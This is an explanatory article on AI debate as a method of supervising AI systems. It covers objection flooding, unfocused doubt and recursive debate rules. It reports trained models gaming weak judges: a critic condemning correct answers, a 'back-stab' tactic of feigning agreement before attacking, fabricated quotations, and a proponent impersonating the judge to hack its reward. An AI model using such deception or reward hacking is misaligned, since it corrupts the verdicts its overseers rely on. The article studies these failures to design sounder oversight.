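# Rules for AI debate that limit floods of objections and unfocused doubt

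## How AI debate works, and why raising doubt is cheaper than answering it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method at OpenAI to address a limit of training by human feedback. Such training rewards outputs that people rate highly, so it stops working once the flaws are too subtle for the raters to see. A second system as capable as the first may still see them, and the debate gives it an incentive to point them out.

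### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains whatever the other loses, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent.

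Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that might change the judge's mind. Neither lists the beaches or the February temperatures. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bob had already found a sufficient reply to her original answer. The full case for the best destination is a branching tree of points and replies, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it, and that path is informative because two strong opponents chose it while competing with each other.

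The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, a debater defending a false answer will usually lose, and training will push both debaters toward honesty. They left it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting, and their own experiment was small. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing pixels, one at a time, to a classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. But the revealed pixels were always accurate, and each program chose exactly three, so neither could win by making more points than the other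 could answer.

Debate is primarily a training method. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes it as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals." The debaters, often two copies of one model, play many games, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. A single transcript is weak evidence that the winning answer is correct. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) that a win counts as evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms.

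Researchers also use debates to inform a judge without training the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this on code and logic problems. Debate helped the judge more than a one-sided presentation did in three of five model pairings, those where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) extends the comparison to human judges.

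The difference between the two uses matters because an untrained critic may never try to flood its opponent with objections, but one rewarded for every win will probably discover the tactic if it works. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind saw something close to this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is training in which another AI supplies the reward). When they set no word limit, the critic wrote longer outputs and was soon winning on almost all prompts.

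In that experiment, as in much of the later work, only one debater, the proponent, proposes an answer and defends it. The other, the critic, attacks it. Either may be the honest one, so the judge does not know whether the critic is exposing a real error or inventing one.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can settle only problems it can solve within that time. If an AI can give it a solution to check, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. Letting a second AI attack the solution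 extends the range of problems further, as does letting the first AI reply, and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length and both AIs play perfectly, the judge can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

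The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The problem is to decide whether Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on, until a simple check succeeds. Alice tries to make the check succeed, Bob tries to make it fail, and the judge runs it at the end. With perfect play, Alice wins if the answer is yes and Bob wins if it is no.

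Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a debate. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they repeat this until one number is left. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract until the end, then test whether the last number is prime to learn who was lying. If Alice told the truth throughout, the result will match her claim whichever parts Bob picked.

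In this game, Bob gets one objection per round, and he has to say which half he disputes. He cannot raise five objections at once or say only that the total looks wrong somewhere. A debate in ordinary language has no such limits unless its designers add them.

The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Bob must know the true counts to point to the false half. For a range whose upper end takes a thousand binary digits to write, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^500 steps, a number with 151 digits. They offered the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes, in the interview with Filan, called the assumption of unbounded debaters "totally unreasonable." Irving, who first proposed debate, and his co-authors also consider it too strong in *Avoiding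 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). A Bob with ordinary computing power might have good reason to distrust Alice's total but be unable to say which half is wrong, so his honest objection would be vague.

### Objection flooding and unfocused doubt

"AI safety via debate" (2018) claims that in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a false objection is also a lie, and making one often takes very little effort. A critic can write "step four ignores the effect of temperature" in a few seconds, while the proponent may need a derivation and a page of data to show that step four accounts for it.

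*Objection flooding* exploits the fact that objections take less effort to raise than to answer. The critic raises more of them than the proponent can answer, or the judge can weigh, within the limits of the debate. *Unfocused doubt* is the charge that something in an argument is probably wrong, without saying which step. Unlike a flood, it gives the proponent no specific objection to answer, so whichever step the proponent defends, the critic can reply that the error must be in another.

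An invented example puts numbers on flooding. Suppose that the claim is true, that an objection takes one statement and an answer takes three, and that each side has five statements. The critic raises five objections, all baseless. The proponent answers one of them and has two statements left, too few for a second answer. The judge dismisses the objection that met with an answer but has no means of assessing the other four, gives each a 10% chance of being fatal, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is fatal is then

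1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

A true claim now appears about 34% likely to fail, although the judge found every one of the objections improbable.

Letting both sides make more statements worsens the problem. With ten statements each, the critic raises ten objections, the proponent answers three, and the seven unanswered objections bring the apparent chance of failure to 52%. A judge who picks the likelier side would reject the claim. This calculation treats the objections as independent. If the four objections in the first version were the same worry reworded, the judge should count the 10% only once, so a critic who floods the debate benefits from making its objections look unrelated.

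If a critic raises five objections to every claim, true or false, a judge learns nothing from the number of objections. But a judge who therefore ignores unanswered objections will also ignore the one that is right. Reading the objections more closely doesn't help much either. Barnes described to Filan a case in which two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, on a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. The listener can't tell which accusation to pursue.

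Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, which rewards making many arguments. Irving and colleagues instead wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Under that rule, the proponent in the invented example could win with the one answer it has room to give, by showing that one of the critic's objections was bad. They warned, though, that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and keep believing whichever point sounded most convincing. The rule also does little against unfocused doubt, which contains no specific claim to refute. Their closest remark on such doubt is that the judge should reward a plea of ignorance only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified, because debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that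 nobody can know anything for certain.

### The honest critic's problem

One remedy is to make the critic name the faulty step or keep quiet. This looks promising against a dishonest critic because the true argument has no faulty step, so the proponent has to defend only one step, and that step is correct whichever one the critic names.

Now suppose that the proponent is the dishonest one and has built a long argument for a false claim, designed so that the error is hard to find. An honest critic may be sure that the conclusion is false, perhaps because separate reasoning contradicts it, without knowing where the argument goes wrong. The critic may then be able to say only that something in the argument is probably mistaken, which is an accurate statement of what it knows. A rule that stops dishonest critics from raising vague doubts would also stop this critic from raising an honest one.

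Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2020 when they had people debate physics problems. *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", one with a fatal error that neither side can find. The judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or not: a complicated chain of steps, one debater who says the chance of an error is low enough to trust it, and another who says it is too high. Spot checks hardly help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step of the false argument passes, as does every step of the true one.

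The judge therefore cannot work out whom to believe from the wording of the objection. Forbidding vague doubt protects dishonest proponents, but dishonest critics win if the judge gives it full weight. A better rule needs to use some other difference between the two cases, such as how much each debater is willing to bet on its claims, or how many errors the argument could contain and still support its conclusion.

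### Completeness and soundness

Complexity theory supplies two tests for any such rule. A debate protocol has *completeness* if an honest proponent of a true claim can win, whatever the critic does. It has *soundness* if an honest critic can defeat a false claim, whatever the proponent does. Objection flooding threatens completeness, while a ban on vague doubt threatens soundness. Either test is easy to pass alone, because a judge can achieve soundness by rejecting every claim or completeness by accepting every claim.

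*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the tests precisely using two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the claim is true, the honest proponent must get the judge to accept it with probability at least *c*, against every possible critic. If the claim is false, the honest critic must keep the probability of acceptance to at most *s*, against every possible proponent. The honest side must do this with a polynomial amount of computing power, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. This removes the assumption that made the 2018 result so remote from practice.

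The gap between *c* and *s* matters more than their exact values, because repeating the debate widens it. If the judge accepts a true claim in 60% of independent debates, a majority vote over 101 debates accepts it about 98% of the time. But if flooding pushes the acceptance rate for true claims below 50%, holding more debates makes the wrong verdict nearly certain.

Designers can favor one of the two guarantees over the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the critic in their 2025 protocol cast doubt on many supporting claims at once. Some correct but delicate arguments lose as a result, and they accept this loss of completeness for the sake of safety. The protocol's soundness guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions, so debaters at equilibrium could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves its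 guarantee for each question separately.

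## What critics do when their objections are unrestricted

In a basic debate, the critic learns what counts as a good objection from its reward, since the rules don't define one. In 2026, researchers published the first experiments that trained capable language models as critics long enough to see what they learn from this reward.

### A critic that condemned every proposal

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic increasingly misled the judge as training went on. That experiment used a format called propose-critique-decide. In the two-turn version, the proponent offers a solution and the critic critiques it, then the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn version adds a rebuttal by the proponent and a final response by the critic, so the critic speaks last in both.

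The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B learned to play both proponent and critic. The judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the Qwen model itself, a stronger judge, in another. Each training step contained 512 debates, with eight attempts at each of 64 questions. Two comparison runs had no critic. In one, the reward came from the true answers, which should give the best result available. In the other, the judge read only the proposal. The researchers expected this run to do worst, because a weak judge makes many mistakes and the proponent might learn to exploit them.

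The proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats finished between the two comparison runs, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart because that judge could classify nearly every proposal correctly from the start.

The verdicts, however, got worse. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped steeply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and by less. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or saying that it fell short of a proof. This is unfocused doubt, and it worked without a flood of objections. It worked even against correct answers, because almost any short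 solution to a competition problem can be criticized for not being a full proof.

In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to delay its objection. In its first critique, it said that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proponent with nothing to rebut. In the final turn, it declared the proposal wrong. The researchers named this the back-stab strategy.

The team acknowledged the experiment's limits. The published curves come from a single random seed and one dataset. The team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic, and had to some extent been aiming for a positive result. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training began, and they think this led the team to make the task harder by capping the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some of the rise in accuracy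 may therefore come from the model learning to work within the cap. These problems make the ranking of the runs weak evidence. The critic's behavior is better supported, because it appeared with both judges and is plain in the transcripts.

### Why accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

The proponent in the Qwen experiment could improve even while the judge rejected its correct answers, because training depended only on the differences between attempts at the same question. Each proposal's reward was compared with the average over the eight attempts.

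Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. It would be a very poor way to make decisions, since it rejects four out of five correct proposals. But if half of the proposals are correct, the average acceptance rate is 12.5%. The judge accepts correct proposals 7.5 percentage points more often than average and wrong ones 7.5 points less often, so training still favors the correct ones. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied similar debates in 2026, notes more generally that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. The signal disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts correct and wrong proposals at the same low rate.

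The harm such a critic does therefore depends on what the debate is for. A developer who trains a model and then uses only its opening answers can tolerate many false rejections, but anyone who relies on the verdict cannot. With an acceptance rate of 20% for true claims, the debate fails the test of completeness.

In their post about the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues take the developer's side and compare the critic to a defense attorney, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic that lies is doing its job. That is reasonable as long as real flaws remain easier to argue than invented ones, but the results with the Llama judge show how much a critic can reduce that difference.

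### The same incentive with a better judge

The DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proponent and critic, on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training. It voted eight times on each debate. If a fraction *r* of the votes went to the proponent, the proponent received a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. In the main version, the proponent gave a solution and the critic replied. This critic too spoke last and gained only from votes against the proponent.

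The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and applied a penalty that grew with any excess. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed.

With the limits in place, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training with the judge and no critic, and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain of two points is small. The team estimated a 99.87% probability that debate is better, but this is overconfident, as they acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

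After accuracy peaked, the proponent trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proponent did not develop these tricks, its accuracy leveled off near the peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer.

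The DeepMind critic's manner of arguing partly degraded, as the Qwen critic's had. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, although its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. A second prompt, which told it to attack, led to the same behavior. The trained critic pointed out steps that the proponent had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

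The critic became much less scrupulous when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its responses under fifty words. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the proponent of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals. The reward scheme had not changed, but the judge was easier to bluff, and the critic learned during training to exploit this.

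Wells and colleagues traced their critic's behavior to the format, in which the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects the proposal. The main DeepMind runs shared both features, yet their verdicts stayed informative, so these features can't be the whole explanation. The DeepMind judge was more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and its prompt included a warning that the critic had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. The DeepMind critic also had far less room than the one in the Qwen experiment, where the 768-token cap allows roughly 550 words per turn and the critic had two turns in the four-turn format. The DeepMind team's variations suggest that both differences matter, since using a weaker judge and removing the word limit each made the results worse.

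How often the proponent is wrong probably matters too. Even at its best, the DeepMind proponent got about a quarter of its solutions wrong, so a critic could win often by finding mistakes. If 95% of proposals were correct, a critic that reported only real errors could win at most 5% of its debates, and could win more only by misleading the judge. If this is right, critics have more incentive to make spurious objections as the proponent gets better, which is awkward for a method intended to supervise very capable systems.

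### Penalties for spurious critiques

The Qwen team suggested two repairs, one for each cause. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proponent can show that a critique is spurious. At present, a critic risks nothing by attacking a correct proposal. If it stays silent, the judge will probably accept the proposal and the critic will get no reward, but if it attacks, it gets a reward whenever the judge wavers.

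The size of the penalty matters less than who imposes it. Suppose the critic earns 1 for a rejection, 0 for an acceptance or for silence, and pays *P* if the judge rules its critique spurious. Against a correct proposal, say, a baseless attack wins 60% of the time and the judge rules it spurious 20% of the time. The attack is then worth

0.6 − 0.2*P*,

so any penalty above 3 makes silence the better choice. Against a wrong proposal, say that an honest attack wins 70% of the time, while a glib proponent gets it ruled spurious 10% of the time. That attack is worth 0.7 − 0.1*P*, which stays positive up to a penalty of 7. Any value between 3 and 7 deters the baseless attack and spares the honest one. But if the proponent can get honest critiques ruled spurious 25% of the time, honest criticism stops paying at 2.8, and no penalty separates the two.

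The repair therefore needs a judge that is better at ruling on critiques than it was at ruling on proposals, or at least one that makes fewer mistakes against honest critics than against dishonest ones. There is some reason to doubt that judges will meet either condition. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a fixed proponent and gave the critic the true answers during training. The critic learned well when its task was to say whether a solution was correct. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it learned slowly even though it had the true answers, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

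The penalty also works only when a critique is specific enough to refute, and unfocused doubt is not. Penalizing only refuted critiques would give the critic more reason to be vague, but extending the penalty to vague critiques would also punish an honest critic who cannot locate the mistake.

A milder alternative is to reward the critic for agreeing. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate, points out in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that conceding makes no sense in the propose-critique-decide format unless the critic is rewarded for it. In preliminary runs, the DeepMind team tried a version that allowed draws, but it did no better than training without a critic.

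### Who speaks last

The second repair is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can see the other's. The critic could then no longer fit its closing attack to the proponent's closing defense. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had debaters speak simultaneously and see only each other's earlier turns. But each debater defended an assigned answer to a reading-comprehension question, so we can infer little from the experiment about a critic whose only task is to attack.

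Elasky points out that simultaneous statements would not stop the back-stab, because a critic that has pretended to agree can still save its attack for the final statement, when the proponent cannot respond. The proponent would also gain the same reason to hold arguments back. Elasky adds that the judge must still read one statement before the other, which may give the second some advantage.

American policy debate, a competitive format for high school and college teams, deals with the problem differently. As *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes it, each side first gives speeches that lay out its arguments, then gives rebuttals that may not introduce new ones. The side defending the proposition has the burden of proof and speaks first and last. Elasky proposes a similar rule for AI debates, under which a debater must raise an argument in its first speech unless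 the argument answers something new from the other side. A critic that opened by agreeing could not later raise objections it had held back.

This rule looks like the best answer to the back-stab, but it has drawbacks. The judge has to recognize which arguments are new, and a weak judge may not. An honest critic that finds a fatal error late cannot raise it. The rule also does not restrict what a critic may say in its first speech, which is where policy debaters, many of whom read at about 300 words a minute, pile up their arguments. The two-turn critic in the Qwen experiment had only one speech, so the rule would not have affected it.

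### What a right of reply is worth

The other two experiments of 2026 used neither of the Qwen team's repairs, but both tried something close to the policy-debate order, in which the proponent answers the critique and then the debate ends. The DeepMind team found that the reply didn't help its standard judge, whose verdicts were already holding up. It helped the weakened judge a good deal. Verdicts stayed informative for longer than with the critique alone, and the solutions were almost as accurate as those achieved with the standard judge and no reply. The proponent learned to use bold type and capitals in its replies and to accuse the critic of misconduct, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides.

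Arcadia Alignment tested replies without training any model. It used best-of-N selection, generating many outputs and keeping the one that scored highest. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to every critique, for a total of about 52,500 texts. A weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by answering yes or no, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

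From these scores they could calculate what a more or less strongly optimized debater would have done. If a debater draws *n* outputs at random from a pool of *N* and keeps the best, it ends up with the output ranked *k*th from the bottom with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The calculation works backward from the end of the debate. The critic selects the critiques that hurt each solution most, and the proponent then selects the solutions that best survive those critiques. The measure of success is how often the selected solution is correct.

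The 28 questions covered competitive programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sonnet solved each question sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the grid puzzles. In both domains, the full debate did better than a proponent that was just given more tokens to think with.

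The Lean proofs were the exception. A critique helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy while making the proponent more likely to win, and extra thinking helped more than either. Rebuttals may have persuaded the judge without informing it because a Lean proof often depends on details such as whether a named lemma exists in the library. The proponent can assert these details confidently, and a judge that cannot run the checker has to trust them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which staged debates between untrained models and allowed the critic to agree, found no benefit from rebuttals. Rebuttals seem worth allowing when the judge is weak and the rebuttal contains something the judge can check.

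### Whether the critic needs training at all

In Arcadia Alignment's most surprising result, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques led to solutions no more accurate than taking whatever critique the model happened to write. When a rebuttal followed, there was a slight apparent benefit on the programming problems, but it was too small to distinguish from noise. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that extra critiques did help when they averaged the judge's scores over them. Most of the benefit came from this averaging, and little from picking the most damaging critique.

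The DeepMind team found the opposite in its preliminary runs, where a critic that stayed fixed while the proponent trained did no better than having no critic. The team concluded that the two must learn together, so developers may not be able to avoid the trouble described above by leaving the critic untrained.

The difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. Best-of-N selection can only choose among solutions that the model would have written anyway, one question at a time. Training can discover a trick that works on every question, like the DeepMind proponent's habit of impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic gives it a fixed target to learn against. Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot capture such universal tricks. The same limit applies to the critics. Their prompt forbade them to concede and asked for one to three specific flaws, so they were hostile from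 the start, as critics become in training, but had some of the focus that critics lose in training.

On individual questions, a better critique sometimes changed the judge's estimate sharply, usually because it contained a worked counterexample. One programming problem asked for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. The proponent had guessed a formula from a single example. In one critique, the critic tested the formula on a center with two neighbors, got 6 both from the formula and by its own reasoning, and concluded that they matched. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic tested the same case, calculated the true value as 4, and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

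The true value is 5. The first move always reaches a new neighbor, the second returns to the center, and reaching the other neighbor from there takes three more moves on average. The second critique was therefore right that the formula fails, but the number it gave as proof was wrong. The judge reached the correct verdict by relying on a specific figure that it had evidently not checked, and a dishonest critic could have supplied such a figure just as easily.

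On another problem, even the strongest critiques failed to produce a counterexample. The program was wrong, and the critic plausibly blamed a search method that can skip over the best value. But the program gave the right answer on the critic's example, and the critic then said only that a longer case could go wrong. Selecting more strongly for damaging critiques made the results on this problem worse. These critics also had no private scratchpad, so they tended to announce flaws and then withdraw them in front of the judge. This made the judge suspicious of the real flaw when they reached it.

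## Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim

Debates between people had gone wrong in similar ways earlier. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the debate game to test whether someone without expertise can get correct answers from experts.

### Why free-form debates failed

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood the subject argued before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer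 more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted to see a clear and systematic advantage for honesty, which a small improvement over some baseline would not show.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. The crowdworkers tended to rush, so the team brought in better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

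Dishonest debaters got away with false answers by refusing to stay on one point. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of its own. This gave the judge more open questions to follow, and judges found it hard to remember which points a debater had dealt with. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most compelling parts of their own cases.

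A dishonest debater could also control the framework by breaking the problem down wrongly and then filling in claims that were individually true. The honest debater then had to attack the opponent's argument, which seemed to go worse than building its own. These are the team's impressions, without supporting win rates. If they are right, they count against formats in which one side only attacks, including those of the 2026 experiments.

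### The structured format

In response, the team had both sides argue and attack. They also made the debate *recursive*, so that each round continues on one point selected from the previous round and sets the rest aside.

1. Each side supports its position with two to four subclaims. Both write at the same time, and position and subclaims together may take up no more than 250 characters.
2. Both sides then object, again at the same time, to subclaims in the other's argument or to its overall structure.
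3. Each side concedes or contests the objections to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One contested objection goes forward with the claim it attacks. The next round concerns only this pair, with one side defending the claim and the other the objection.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

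The judge may look at earlier rounds to understand what the final claim means, but rules only on whether adding the objection makes that claim more accurate and helpful. The team also told judges to assume that one debater is completely honest. A debater who is proven to have lied even once then loses, and anything both debaters accept counts as true. This is much easier than weighing the overall strength of two long arguments. Early in training, the assumption will often be false, because both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues say honesty is still the best strategy as long as judges who make this assumption prefer it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They had not settled how the assumption would affect training.

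The option to concede helps against quibbling. The Google DeepMind critic complained that a problem did not say whether a number had to be real. In this format, the proponent could accept adding "assuming that the number is real" to its solution without giving anything up.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate recursion with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest side claims nine.

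| Round | Dishonest side's claim | Honest side's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

In Alice and Bob's prime-counting game, the dishonest side splits its range into parts, and the honest side objects to a part whose count is too high. At least one part's count must be too high, as long as the parts do not overlap. By the third round, the judge only needs to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime.

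### What happens to a flood of objections

The saving grows with the length of the argument. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and an honest critic can find the error. In each round, the proponent states the result reached at the midpoint of the remaining steps, and the critic disputes the half that contains the false step. The first round leaves 512 steps, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

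Computer scientists use the same procedure to settle disputes on blockchains, where rerunning a long computation is too expensive. In *opML* (2024), two parties who disagree about a program's output compare the program's state halfway through the run, which halves the disputed stretch, and repeat this until one step is left for arbitration. *Dave* (2024) also finds the first state where two claimed histories of a computation differ, then checks a single transition to eliminate one of the claims.

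These disputes are easier to settle than a debate in two respects. An honest party can run the program itself, so it always knows which half to dispute, while an honest debater may not know where the error is. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which presents a system called TrueBit, also assumes that the judges never make a mistake, although they have very little computing capacity. Human judges do make mistakes.

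A dishonest critic can also flood a true claim with objections. In the earlier hypothetical example, five baseless objections made such a claim look 34% likely to fail. With recursion, the proponent contests all five, which takes no more effort than raising them. Only one then goes forward, so the proponent has to answer only that one, and the judge never assesses the other four. If each objection has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, the critic wins 10% of the time whether it raises five objections or fifty.

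Raising more objections still helps the critic a little if it can choose which one goes forward, because it is more likely to find a point on which the judge is easy to fool. If four objections each have a 10% chance of fooling the judge and a fifth has a 30% chance, the critic will choose the fifth and win 30% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example closer to real use, in which one AI submits a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can quickly check the version number without reading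 the program. If the reviewer had also raised twenty complaints about style, they would not have affected the verdict.

Some evidence suggests that models benefit from focusing on the point where they disagree. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) tests this on questions that require combining several facts. The models debate only the part of their reasoning that differs, and each sees the part already agreed, its own version of the disputed part and short descriptions of the competing claims. A small Qwen model using this method correctly answered 67.2% of the questions in HotpotQA, a standard test, compared with 63.0% in an ordinary debate among several models. However, these models were cooperating to find the answer, and none had a reason to mislead. The result therefore supports focusing on disagreements in general, but it doesn't show how well recursion works against an opponent who tries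 to exploit it.

### Who chooses the disputed pair

The 2019 rules did not settle who should choose the pair that goes forward. An honest debater who contests only what it knows to be wrong will never have to defend a falsehood, whichever pair is chosen. But the choice determines whether the debate ends on a point the judge can decide.

In most protocols, including the one in the 2018 proof, the critic chooses which subclaim to debate next. This finds an error fastest if the critic is honest and knows where the error is. But if the proponent is honest, there is no error to find, and a dishonest critic will choose the true subclaim that the judge understands least. In the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic puts a probability on each subclaim, and then the proponent chooses which one to debate.

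Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest side choose, "in order to be conservative." This makes sense only as a test, since in real use nobody knows which side is dishonest. If the honest side wins even then, it should also win when someone else chooses. But the rule lets the dishonest side keep its own false subclaims out of the debate by always sending forward one of its objections to the honest argument. In the prime-counting example, it would drop the inflated count and dispute the honest count of four primes between 11 and 20. The honest side could win by naming them. In a physics debate, though, the honest argument may include a true step that no layperson would believe. Designers could make sure both arguments are examined by running a second debate on the other one, though this would roughly double the work.

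A third possibility is to leave the choice to chance. In the 2020 version of the rules, Barnes and Christiano suggest that each debater propose a pair and that one of the two be picked at random. The honest side's pair is then picked about half the time. In the other rounds, the dishonest side can keep returning to the same question, so the debate may never reach a point that the judge understands. If the honest side's pair is picked in five of ten rounds and the other five are wasted, the 1,024-step argument shrinks to 32 steps instead of one. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to make debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose.

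Chance can also select among the subclaims directly, which has the attraction that nobody needs to know where the error is. For an argument of 1,024 steps with a single false one, this is nearly useless, because ten random choices in a row find the error once in 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues show that the odds are much better when a conclusion can survive some errors. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and the proponent says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that the proponent has counted wrongly. A paper picked at random from the proponent's two thirds is therefore a false one with probability

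(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

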